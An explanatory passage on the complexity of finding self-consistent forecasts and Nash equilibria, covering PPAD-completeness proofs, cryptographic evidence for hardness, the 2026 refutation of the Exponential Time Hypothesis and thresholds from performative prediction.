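With only three published numbers and a moderate Lipschitz constant, trying every point on a grid takes about a million queries at a tolerance ε of 0.01, so no construction could make the problem hard at an everyday tolerance. The number of queries becomes exponential only if ε shrinks exponentially as the input grows.

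With more published numbers, the problem is hard even on much coarser grids. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, fold a long side of the grid back and forth, which shortens the side and adds a dimension. Repeated folding turns a square grid with 2¹⁵⁰ points a side into a grid with 100 dimensions and only eight points a side. Both have about 2³⁰⁰ cells, and finding a cell with all the colours is PPAD-complete for both kinds of grid.

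### Why two numbers are enough

In three dimensions the wires can pass over and under each other. On a flat square they have to cross, where all the colours might meet and create a fixed point that does not correspond to the end of any path. For some years, theorists knew only that the problem was PPAD-complete with three or more numbers.

Chen and Deng solved this by reconnecting the wires at each crossing. Suppose one wire runs from west to east and another from south to north. In their version, the wire from the west turns north and the wire from the south turns east, so the two don't touch.

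The change alters which start leads to which end, and it may cut off part of a path and close it into a loop. But it neither creates nor removes ends, and any end is a valid solution to End-of-the-Line. The change would not work if the task were to find the far end of one particular path.

Finding a fixed point is therefore PPAD-complete for two published numbers when the tolerance is exponentially small. For one number, bisection reaches a tolerance of 2⁻³⁰⁰ in about 300 queries, so the jump in difficulty comes between one number and two. At everyday tolerances, brute force still works for two or three numbers.

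### Forecasting a game

Games are a natural source of outcome maps. Suppose a commentator publishes a forecast of how likely each player is to choose each action, and the players read it before choosing.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Row gets 1 if the choices match, and Column gets 1 if they differ. The forecast is a pair (p, q), where p is the chance that Row plays heads and q is the chance that Column does. If the commentator announces p = 0.8, Column's best reply is to always play tails. If the commentator announces that Column will always play tails, Row's best reply is to always play tails too, and then Column should switch to heads.

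Best replies jump suddenly when a forecast crosses 0.5, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply to them directly. Nash used a gentler reaction, in which players shift some probability towards actions that would do better against the forecast. Let x_j be the forecast probability that a player chooses action j. Let g_j be the amount by which action j would earn more than the player's forecast mixture, or zero if it would earn no more. Let G be the sum of the player's g_j. The new probability of action j is

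(x_j + g_j) / (1 + G).

If the forecast is (0.8, 0.6), Row would earn 0.6 from heads and 0.56 from the forecast mixture, so heads has a gain of 0.04 and tails has none. Row's chance of heads moves from 0.8 to 0.84/1.04, or about 0.808, so the forecast was nearly right about Row. Column would earn 0.8 from tails and 0.44 from the forecast mixture, so tails has a gain of 0.36. Column's chance of heads falls from 0.6 to 0.6/1.36, or about 0.441, which means the forecast was badly wrong about Column.

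The only self-consistent forecast is (0.5, 0.5). If q were above 0.5, Row would keep shifting towards heads until p was 1. But with p at 1, Column would shift towards tails until q was 0, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a q below 0.5. With q at 0.5, it stays there only if heads and tails earn Column the same, which requires p to be 0.5.

In every game, the fixed points of Nash's map are exactly the Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium no action has a gain, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, at a fixed point x_j + g_j = x_j(1 + G), so g_j = x_jG for every action. Each player must be using some action that earns no more than the mixture, since a mixture can't earn less than all of its parts. For that action g_j is zero and x_j is not, so G must be zero. No action then earns more than the mixture, so the player has no reason to deviate.

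If the players use exact best replies, the equilibrium forecast is self-consistent in a rather weak sense. After the announcement (0.5, 0.5), heads and tails are equally good for both players, so neither has a reason to depart from the forecast or to fulfil it by tossing a fair coin.

A short program can compute Nash's map, and Daskalakis and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant, so one can find an approximate equilibrium by finding an approximately self-consistent forecast. Computing an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, therefore belongs to PPAD. In matching pennies, for example, their formulas guarantee that if a forecast has a residual of one millionth, neither player can gain more than about 0.0035 by deviating. The tolerance is needed because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities.

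Economists use Nash equilibrium to predict what people will do, and Daskalakis and colleagues think that hardness would undermine such predictions: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If a forecaster publicly announced an equilibrium, the players would not have to find one themselves. Each could check it by comparing the payoffs of their own actions, but the forecaster would still have to find it.

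### Games that do arithmetic

Nash's maps are a special kind of outcome map, so finding their fixed points could have been easier than the general problem. Papadimitriou conjectured that it was just as hard. More than a decade later, he, Daskalakis and Goldberg proved it by building games whose equilibria carry out calculations.

Each player in these games has two actions, stop and go, and the probability of going represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players, called gadgets, perform single operations. The gadget for addition has two input players x and y, an output player z and a mediator w. Let X, Y and Z be the probabilities that x, y and z go. The payoffs are as follows:

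- If w stops, w gets 1 for each input player who goes, which is worth X + Y on average.
- If w goes, w gets 1 when z goes, which is worth Z on average.
- z gets 1 for choosing the opposite of w.

Suppose that X is 0.3 and Y is 0.4. If Z were above 0.7, the mediator w would earn more by going, so it would always go. Then z would always stop, which would make Z zero. If Z were below 0.7, w would always stop and z would always go, which would make Z equal to 1. Both cases contradict their assumption about Z, so Z is exactly 0.7 in every equilibrium. At that value w is indifferent between going and stopping, and it goes half the time, which makes z indifferent too. If X + Y is above 1, Z is 1.

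Other payoffs give other operations. If w gets 1 for stopping only when both x and y go, stopping is worth X times Y, because the players randomise independently, so the gadget multiplies. We can join gadgets into a game that computes the wire-in-a-cube map. Three players represent a forecast, a network of others computes the outcome, and a last set of gadgets forces the first three players to copy that outcome, so the two must agree in any equilibrium. The game can feed its output back into its input in this way, unlike an ordinary circuit, because an equilibrium has to satisfy the conditions of all the gadgets at once.

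The difficult operation is comparison, which the game uses to find which cell of the cube a forecast is in. The comparison gadget gives 0 or 1 when its inputs differ, but it can give anything when they are equal. No gadget can avoid this, because a perfectly reliable one could be used to recreate the donors who make victory certain when the forecast is below 0.5 and defeat certain otherwise. That game would have no equilibrium, which Nash's theorem rules out. Daskalakis and colleagues get around the problem by computing the map at many points close to the forecast and averaging the results. Only a few of those points lie on a boundary between cells, so the faulty comparisons have little effect on the average.

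### Down to two players

The resulting game has a player for every step of the calculation, so its full payoff tables would be too large to write out. For 50 players with two actions each, they would need 50 × 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. The game has a short description only because each player's payoff depends on just a few other players.

To get a game with a small payoff table, the proof divides the players into groups and gives each group a "lawyer" who acts for all its members. Players who affect each other's payoffs go in different groups, so that no lawyer has a conflict of interest. A lawyer for m clients has 2m actions, a stop and a go for each client. Lawyers could gain by favouring the clients with the best payoffs, so they also play a high-stakes side game that forces them to give each client almost the same total probability.

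Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) announced the result for games with four or more players in September 2005, in the first version of their paper. By November, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2005) had extended it to three-player games in *Three-Player Games Are Hard*, and Chen and Deng did the same independently.

Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. There had been good reasons to expect this case to be easier. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium, and the method of dividing players into groups, each represented by a lawyer, did not seem to work with only two lawyers.

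In their game, the first player holds all the numbers in the calculation and the second player holds all the mediators. Each player has a pair of actions, high and low, for each number or mediator they hold. The side game is a large version of matching pennies in which the first player tries to choose the pair that corresponds to the second player's. With 100 pairs, each pair gets a probability of about 0.01. The fraction of that probability on the high action represents the number, so 0.004 on high and 0.006 on low stands for 0.4. In the version that Chen and colleagues published later, the stakes for 100 pairs are 2 million, while the gadgets change any payoff by at most 1. This keeps the probability of each pair within one millionth of 0.01.

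For addition, when the output is less than the sum of the inputs, small bonuses lead the second player to use only the mediator's high action. Other bonuses lead the first player to copy the mediator's choice for the output, which moves the output to its maximum. When the output is greater than the sum, the second player uses only the mediator's low action, and the first player moves the output to zero. The output can therefore settle only at the sum, or at the maximum if the sum is larger than that, as in the larger game.

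The second player's expected payoff from any action in this game is a weighted sum of the first player's probabilities, so the game provides no way to multiply two of its numbers together. Chen and Deng succeeded because the only multiplication the calculation needs is by constants.

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the finished proof as making every equilibrium of a two-player game simulate the End-of-the-Line circuits gate by gate. The first proofs required an exponentially small ε. Chen and colleagues extended the result to an ε that shrinks only polynomially, such as 1/n for a game with n actions per player, although finding an equilibrium is easier when ε stays fixed as the game grows. A commentator who could quickly publish a self-consistent forecast for every two-player game could therefore also find an approximately self-consistent forecast for any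 outcome map with a short program and a known Lipschitz constant. The commentator would translate the map into a game and forecast how the two players will act.

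## How strong is the evidence that PPAD-complete problems are hard?

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard. If P = NP, every search problem whose answers are quick to check has a polynomial-time algorithm, including finding approximately self-consistent forecasts. P versus NP was still open in December 2026. That month, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

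Even a proof that P ≠ NP would probably not settle whether PPAD-complete problems are hard. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* points out that, by Megiddo's argument, nobody can derive their hardness from P ≠ NP alone unless NP = coNP. Most of the evidence comes from cryptography instead.

### A path with a secret key

Cryptography depends on problems that are quick to generate and, as far as anyone knows, slow to solve. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen (2015) found a way to convert such a problem into an instance of End-of-the-Line, so a fast algorithm for PPAD would break the cryptography that depends on it.

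In outline, the path has one node for each number from 1 to, say, 2³⁰⁰. Each number has a stamp, a string of bits computed from the number using a secret key. The successor program contains the key. Given 17 with the right stamp, it returns 18 with the stamp for 18. Given a wrong stamp, it returns its input unchanged, so numbers with wrong stamps are not on any path. A solver can walk forward from 1 but can't jump to the end without the last number's stamp.

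The solver can also read the successor program, so the key has to stay hidden inside readable code. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen therefore assumed that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, provided the two have the same length and always give the same outputs. They also assumed that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, even for attackers with much more than polynomial time.

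End-of-the-Line also needs a predecessor program, and the stamps only help a solver walk forwards. A trick that Charles Bennett devised for reversible computing provides a way to walk back. Each node of a new path records a few marked positions on the old one. The solver may place or remove a marker only just after the start or just after another marker, so it can always undo its last move. With two markers, for example, it can mark position 1, mark 2, clear 1 and mark 3. According to *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), b + 1 markers are enough for a path of fewer than 2ᵇ steps, so the records stay short.

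The weak point was obfuscation, which Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019) still regarded as speculative in *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* because cryptographers had broken many of the proposed schemes. Later work based obfuscation on three more specific problems. In *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues considered these problems well-founded but less thoroughly examined than the usual cryptographic assumptions, and did not want the hardness of PPAD to depend on all three at once.

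### A path with proofs

Other researchers replaced the secret key with a long calculation. A standard example is squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number each time. With 77 as the divisor, squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip ahead. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but the result depends only on the remainder when 1,024 is divided by (7 - 1) × (11 - 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the result is 2⁴ = 16. For a divisor with hundreds of digits and unknown factors, cryptographers know of no method much faster than doing the squarings one by one.

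Each node contains a step count, a number, and a short proof that the number is right for that step. Without the proof, a solver could write any number next to the final step count and present it as the end of a path, without having done the calculation. There must be only one acceptable proof that a solver could find for each step and number, because a second one would create another node and perhaps another path.

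Krzysztof Pietrzak's proof method for repeated squaring repeatedly halves the claim to be checked. Suppose someone claims that four squarings turn 2 into 9, again with 77 as the divisor, and gives 16 as the halfway value. This leaves two shorter claims, that two squarings turn 2 into 16 and that two squarings turn 16 into 9. The checker merges them by picking a random number r, say 3, and computing 2³ × 16 and 16³ × 9, which leave remainders of 51 and 58. If both shorter claims are true, two squarings must turn 51 into 58, and they do, by way of 60. If either is false, the merged claim is also false for almost every r, provided that the divisor is large and suitably chosen. A claim about a million squarings takes about 20 rounds.

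When a proof is stored in a node, there is no checker to pick r. The Fiat-Shamir method, which cryptographers have used for decades, instead computes r with a hash function, a program that scrambles the claim into a random-looking number. A cheat could try different false halfway values until the hash gives a favourable r. The method is secure if no fast algorithm can find such a value.

Choudhuri and colleagues built a path that counts the solutions of a logical formula, with a proof of the running total at every node. Anyone who finds an end of a path has either the correct count or a false total with an accepted proof. A fast algorithm for PPAD would therefore either count solutions quickly, which is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP, or break Fiat-Shamir for this kind of proof. Decades of experience with Fiat-Shamir are only partly reassuring, because its inventors proposed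 it for protocols with a fixed number of rounds, while these proofs need one round for each variable in the formula.

In 2022, Bitansky and colleagues avoided the need to trust an ordinary hash function by showing that a proof method for repeated squaring works with a hash function that Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum had built from learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the problem of finding hidden numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. School algebra solves the equations if there are no errors, but nobody knows a fast method when there are. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would therefore give a polynomial-time attack on either LWE or repeated squaring. Earlier results from LWE had needed it to resist much slower attacks, so PPAD could still have been easy even if LWE was secure in the usual sense.

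Researchers have since tried to do without repeated squaring. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a widely believed assumption about computation in general. Batziou and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Choudhuri that avoids public-key encryption. It assumes that finding short whole-number solutions to certain linear equations is hard, and that some search problems with a planted answer take exponential time.

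In 2026, Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which include LWE. The news page *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted the claim in August. They showed that the algorithm itself can't work, so repairing the proof wouldn't help. Repeated squaring is more vulnerable to quantum computers than LWE, since a large enough one could factor the divisor and get the result without doing all the squarings.

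Almost all of these results are about a much narrower problem than End-of-the-Line. The narrower problem has only one path, and every node shows how far along it lies. PPAD could therefore stay hard even if someone solved this problem and broke all the cryptography behind it. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) gave the first evidence that doesn't rely on the narrower problem. It proves that PPAD contains problems that are hard on average when everyone has access to a random oracle, an idealised hash function with completely random outputs. Any solver that makes only polynomially many queries to the oracle has a negligible chance of solving them. But a real hash function has code that a solver can read, and nobody has replaced the oracle in this proof with a standard cryptographic assumption. The query bounds for outcome maps have a similar limitation, because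 they don't apply to a forecaster who can read the program.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

The cryptographic results mostly rule out polynomial-time algorithms but leave room for slightly slower ones. PPAD-ETH is a conjecture about how much time End-of-the-Line takes, which matters for some theoretical questions. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the conjecture as the claim that every deterministic algorithm for End-of-the-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the combined length of the descriptions of S and P. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a power of log n. A running time of 2^(n/(log n)²) would be compatible with the conjecture, but 2^(n^0.9) would refute it. Rubinstein used PPAD-ETH to study how long it takes to find approximate equilibria.

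The name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with at most three variables each can be satisfied. AI models at two companies independently refuted ETH in October 2026. OpenAI announced its model's algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic has a computer-checkable version of the proof. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

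The savings are small. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 4.5 using base-2 logarithms, so the exponent would fall by about that factor, ignoring constants. Deng and colleagues explain that savings of this kind don't contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original statement already allowed for them.

The new algorithms don't speed up a typical search for the end of a path. Translating End-of-the-Line into 3-SAT takes roughly one variable for each part of the circuits. If nodes have 300 bits and the circuits have 5,000 parts, checking every node takes about 2³⁰⁰ steps. Solving the 3-SAT version with the new algorithms is far slower, because their exponent is about 5,000/√log 5,000, or 1,400. Batziou and colleagues make the same point about the narrower problem with a single path.

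OpenAI's algorithm has no practical benefit, even for 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the programs already in use for satisfiability.

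The refutation did remove one piece of evidence that PPAD-complete problems are hard. Bitansky and colleagues list an earlier hardness result that assumed both ETH and the hardness of a cryptographic problem, and one of those assumptions is now known to be false.

The new savings could also have threatened the version of Choudhuri and colleagues' result that uses a concrete hash function, but they do not refute its assumption that nobody can count the solutions of certain small formulas in polynomial time. If the input has length N, these formulas might have (log N)² variables, and trying every possibility takes N^(log N) steps, or about N²⁰ when N is one million. The new savings, again ignoring constants, would reduce this to about N⁷. The exponent still grows without limit as N grows, so the running time is not polynomial.

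PPAD-ETH has not been refuted, but it now looks less secure. ETH had lasted about 25 years and had received far more attention. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.9) steps would also refute PPAD-ETH, through the translation from End-of-the-Line. Batziou and colleagues responded to the news by basing their work on a weaker conjecture about the narrower problem. They also showed that it follows from strong assumptions about repeated squaring and Fiat-Shamir, so it has some support beyond the lack of a better algorithm.

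### A method that usually works

The Lemke-Howson algorithm usually finds an equilibrium of a two-player game quickly. It starts by adding an imaginary bonus to one player's strategy, large enough that the player always chooses it. It finds the other player's best reply, then gradually lowers the bonus and follows the equilibrium as it changes. Each step brings a strategy into use or drops one. Sometimes the bonus has to rise for a while before it can fall further. When the bonus reaches zero, the players are at an equilibrium of the original game.

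In 2006, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which the number of steps the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes grows exponentially with the number of strategies, whichever strategy it starts from. The simplest of these games can still be solved quickly another way. Both players have the same number of strategies and the only equilibrium uses all of them, so a solver who guesses this can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games in which the players have different numbers of strategies, and guessing which strategies the equilibrium uses takes exponential time on average.

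These games took careful design, and they may be as untypical as the inputs that defeat the simplex method. As a tougher test, Choudhuri and colleagues suggest turning their cryptographic paths into games of reasonable size and running Lemke-Howson on them. Success would be surprising, because it would mean either counting solutions quickly or breaking Fiat-Shamir.

### Adding noise

Smoothed analysis tests whether hard inputs stay hard after small random changes. It measures an algorithm's average running time when an adversary chooses the input and the input is then changed slightly at random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this approach to explain why the simplex method is usually fast in practice. They proved that a version of it takes polynomial time on average after a small random change to any input.

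The same explanation doesn't work for two-player games. Suppose we randomly perturb each payoff by at most σ. A player's expected payoff from any strategy then also changes by at most σ, so if the players use an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game in the original game, neither can gain more than 2σ by deviating. With σ = 1/(2n), where n is the number of actions per player, solving the perturbed game gives a 1/n-Nash equilibrium of the original, and finding one of these is PPAD-complete. An algorithm that was fast on average under perturbations of this size would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

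Noise helps more when a forecaster publishes only a few numbers and wants many digits of precision. Attias and colleagues analyse a brute-force method with pruning. The forecaster covers the possible forecasts with regions of radius r and queries each centre. If a region contains a fixed point, the residual at its centre is at most (1 + L)r, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so the forecaster can discard every region whose centre has a larger residual. The forecaster then divides the remaining regions into smaller ones and repeats the process.

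For the complacent party with f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p, four regions of radius 0.125 are centred at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The residuals at these centres are about 0.61, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.51, and the limit is 1.5 × 0.125, or about 0.19. This rules out every region except the third, which contains the solution at 0.533.

A badly behaved map may have large areas that the forecaster can't rule out because their residuals are slightly too small, so it discards almost nothing until the regions are tiny. Random disturbances make such areas unlikely, so each extra digit of accuracy takes little computation.

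### Ordinary outcome maps

Worst-case hardness would mean only that every fast algorithm fails on some outcome maps. The cryptographic results also give a fast way to generate instances on which, if the assumptions hold, every fast algorithm almost always fails. But in an outcome map built from such an instance, people's reactions to a forecast would have to encode repeated squaring or the counting of solutions to a formula, and voters and campaign managers have no reason to react that way.

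A saboteur who controlled enough campaign money could make a self-consistent forecast hard to find by letting a program of this kind decide how to spend the money after each forecast. Bitansky and colleagues proved that their instances stay hard even for a solver who sees all the random choices used to make them, so the saboteur wouldn't know a self-consistent forecast either. This mainly threatens forecasts with many numbers, since brute force still works for two or three.

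No general theorem shows whether the problem is hard or easy for outcome maps that nobody designed to be difficult. The Lemke-Howson algorithm's record is encouraging, but it comes from games, and the argument about disturbed payoffs shows that a little noise in the payoffs is not enough to explain the algorithm's success.

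## How strongly must a forecast influence events before finding a consistent one becomes hard?

A forecaster whose announcements barely affect events can find a consistent forecast by publishing a guess, observing the outcome and correcting it repeatedly. Researchers in performative prediction, the area of machine learning that studies models whose use changes the data, have worked out how strong the influence can become before this method stops working. It can fail once the influence reaches 1, on a scale defined below. Just above 1, finding a consistent forecast can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, but only if the forecaster wants a very small residual.

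### Performative stability

A lender trains a model on past loans and uses it to set interest rates, which affect who defaults. The lender can retrain the model on the new loans, but the new model changes the rates, and so the defaults, again. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of all the available models on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data leaves the model unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give the lender a reason to replace them.

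Self-consistent forecasts are a special case. Let the model be the published forecast p, let z be the outcome (1 for a win and 0 for a defeat), and let the loss function be ½(p - z)². The mean of a set of outcomes minimizes the average squared distance to them, so a forecast is stable exactly when it equals the mean of the outcomes it brings about, which is the condition f(p) = p.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest possible loss. For the complacent party with f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p, the stable forecast is about 0.533. Announcing 0.525 gives a very slightly lower average loss, because it raises the party's chance to 0.5375, and an event further from even odds is easier to predict. The 0.525 forecast is performatively optimal but not self-consistent.

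The influence parameter ρ combines three numbers:

- L is the sensitivity of the data, the largest distance the distribution moves per unit of change in the model.
- β is the largest change in the slope of the loss per unit of change in the data.
- α is the smallest curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the model changes.

ρ is defined as Lβ/α. With squared loss, the slope is p - z, which changes by one unit for each unit of change in p or z, so α and β are both 1 and ρ = L. For a single yes-or-no event, L is also the Lipschitz constant of the outcome map. With several events, the full distribution can move further than the averages, but the best forecast depends only on the averages. For forecasts, we can therefore take ρ to be the Lipschitz constant of f.

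### Republishing the outcome

Retraining a forecast under squared loss means publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that retraining converges when ρ is below 1. If two models are a distance s apart, their data differ by at most Ls, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βLs. Because the loss has curvature of at least α, its lowest point moves by at most βLs/α, or ρs. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ.

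For the campaign that shifts effort between two districts, f₁ = 0.6 - 0.3p₁ + 0.3p₂, f₂ = 0.4 + 0.3p₁ - 0.3p₂, and ρ is 0.6. If the first forecast is 0.6 for district 1 and 0.4 for district 2, republishing changes the district 1 forecast to 0.54, then 0.576, then 0.554. Its error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time, from 0.0375 to 0.0225 to 0.0135 to 0.0081.

The number of rounds depends on ρ and on the desired accuracy, but not on how many districts the forecast covers. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a million takes 28 rounds when ρ is 0.6, about 1,400 when it is 0.99, and about 14 million when it is 0.999999.

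At ρ = 1, republishing can continue forever without reaching a consistent forecast. If f(p) = 1 - p, announcing 0.8 produces 0.2, and announcing 0.2 produces 0.8 again. Anagnostides and colleagues use an equivalent example and point out that other methods still work at this strength. One is the ellipsoid method, which extends bisection to any number of dimensions and which Sikorski, Tsay and Woźniakowski applied to fixed points in 1993.

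Suppose the forecaster queries a forecast p and gets the outcome f(p), and let p* be a self-consistent forecast. Since ρ is at most 1, f(p) is no further from f(p*) than p is from p*. But f(p*) is p*, so p* is at least as close to f(p) as to p. The forecaster can therefore discard every point closer to p than to f(p), which is everything on p's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them.

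This cut avoids the mistake that made bisection fail for the districts with f₁ = 0.3 + 0.5p₂ and f₂ = 0.3 - 0.25p₁. When the forecast is 0.5 for both districts, the solution is about 0.15 from the outcome and 0.32 from the forecast in straight-line distance, so the new cut keeps the solution.

The method surrounds the remaining forecasts with an ellipsoid, queries its centre, uses the answer to cut away part of it, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. Its running time is polynomial in the number of districts and the number of digits of accuracy, even when ρ is exactly 1.

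### Weakening a hard map

Above 1, no such method works for every map. Suppose that T is an outcome map for many districts with a Lipschitz constant of 5, and that finding a forecast with a residual of 0.01 is hard. Now imagine an electorate that mostly does what the forecast predicts and only slightly follows T:

g(x) = (1 - λ)x + λT(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

Subtracting x from both sides gives

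g(x) - x = λ(T(x) - x).

The two maps have the same self-consistent forecasts, and at every forecast the residual of g is λ times the residual of T. If the forecast changes by s, the first part of g changes by (1 - λ)s and the second by at most 5λs, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1 + 4λ. With λ = 0.01, it is at most 1.04. Finding a forecast with a residual of 0.0001 for g is then just as hard as finding one with a residual of 0.01 for T.

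This step, called damping, also carries over the 1989 query bound, because a forecaster who sees g(x) can work out T(x). Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that some maps require a number of queries exponential in d even when ρ exceeds 1 by only a constant multiple of ε.

Damping weakens the map and tightens the required tolerance by the same factor. In the example, each district's residual under T is at most 1, so its outcome under g differs from its forecast by at most 0.01. A forecaster who accepts errors of 0.01 in each district can publish any forecast, so the search is hard only at finer tolerances.

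### The hardness theorem

Anagnostides and colleagues gave an explicit constant, proving that finding an ε-stable forecast is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + ε/ε′, where ε′ is about 0.0147. This bound on ρ is 1.68 for ε = 0.01, 1.068 for ε = 0.001 and 1.0068 for ε = 0.0001. The constant ε′ comes from the hardness of approximately solving PureCircuit, the puzzle about assigning values to the parts of a circuit.

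Here ε is not quite the residual. A forecast p is ε-stable if every permitted forecast q satisfies

Σ (q_i - p_i)(p_i - f_i(p)) ≥ -ε.

The left side is the rate at which the loss on the current data starts to change as the forecast moves from p towards q. The condition guarantees a straight-line residual of at most √ε. The condition is stricter than it may look because it adds up errors over all districts. For example, if a forecaster announces 0.5 in each of 100 districts and ε is 0.01, the gaps between forecast and outcome can total at most 0.02.

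The theorem holds even for squared loss and affine shifts, where the average outcome is a linear function of the forecast plus a constant. A forecaster can recover this function with d + 1 queries, but solving linear equations may then not be enough to find a consistent forecast, because the theorem allows the average outcome to lie outside the range of permitted forecasts. If forecasts must lie between 0 and 1 and the average outcome is 1.2, the best permitted forecast is 1.

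Retraining therefore follows the linear formula only until a number reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. If the forecaster knows which numbers are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between, algebra gives the remaining values. But d numbers have 3ᵈ such combinations, or about 10²⁰⁷ for 435 districts. The theorem implies that no method can always find the right combination quickly unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. If the linear formula always gives valid probabilities, linear programming quickly finds a self-consistent forecast, however strongly the forecast influences events.

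Anagnostides and colleagues extended the hardness result to almost any convex set of permitted forecasts, which would include the triangle of forecasts for three candidates. Because those forecasts contain so few numbers, the tolerance again has to be exponentially small for the problem to be hard.

A forecaster might try to reduce ρ by adding a penalty to the loss, which adds curvature and so raises α. But retraining may then converge to a forecast that isn't self-consistent. Suppose f(p) = 2p - 0.6, clipped to [0, 1]. The self-consistent forecasts are 0, 0.6 and 1. Adding a penalty of 0.75(p - 0.5)² raises α from 1 to 2.5 and lowers ρ from 2 to 0.8, so retraining converges, but to a forecast of 0.3, which brings about an outcome of 0.

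### How far above 1 is still easy

Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, found a simple method that works slightly above 1. The forecaster keeps returning a little towards the first forecast x₀. Each new forecast is

w × x₀ + (1 - w) × (the last outcome),

where w is a small fixed weight. Each round now multiplies distances by at most (1 - w)ρ, which is below 1 as long as ρ is less than about 1 + w. The forecasts therefore settle down. They settle at a point x where x = wx₀ + (1 - w)f(x), which rearranges to

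f(x) - x = w(f(x) - x₀).

If no two permitted forecasts are more than D apart, the residual there is at most wD. A forecaster who wants a residual of ε can set w to nearly ε/D, so the method works for ρ up to about 1 + ε/D.

For f(p) = 1 - p, starting at 0.8 with w = 0.01, the forecasts settle at about 0.5015, where the residual, the gap between f(p) and p, is 0.003. If we measure the distance between two forecasts by their largest difference in any district, D is 1 however many districts there are. With ρ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, about 1,060 queries are then enough for either three districts or 435.

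Diakonikolas notes that, for distances measured this way, the 1989 bound implies that a query-based search needs exponentially many queries in d once ρ is above 1 + Cε/D, for some constant C. Apart from the constant, then, no query-based method can efficiently handle a larger ρ than this one does. With straight-line distance, D is √d, so for 100 districts and a tolerance of 0.01, the method works only for ρ up to about 1.001.

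The running time grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is too slow when the forecast must be accurate to dozens of digits. Anagnostides and colleagues have an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of digits, but it requires ρ to exceed 1 by no more than a multiple of ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, ρ can exceed 1 by only 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants. The algorithm first finds a probability distribution over forecasts that satisfies a weaker condition on average, then uses its mean. Taking the mean adds no error when ρ is at most 1. When ρ is just above 1, it adds an error roughly proportional to the excess. Nobody knows whether an algorithm this fast exists for the whole range that Diakonikolas covers.

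| Influence ρ, in straight-line distance | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | republishing the outcome converges | about log(1/ε)/(1 - ρ) queries when ρ is close to 1 |
| up to 1 | the ellipsoid method works | polynomial in d and the digits of ε |
| up to 1 + a multiple of ε⁴ | the algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues works | polynomial in d and the digits of ε |
| up to about 1 + ε/D | the method of Diakonikolas works | roughly D/ε queries |
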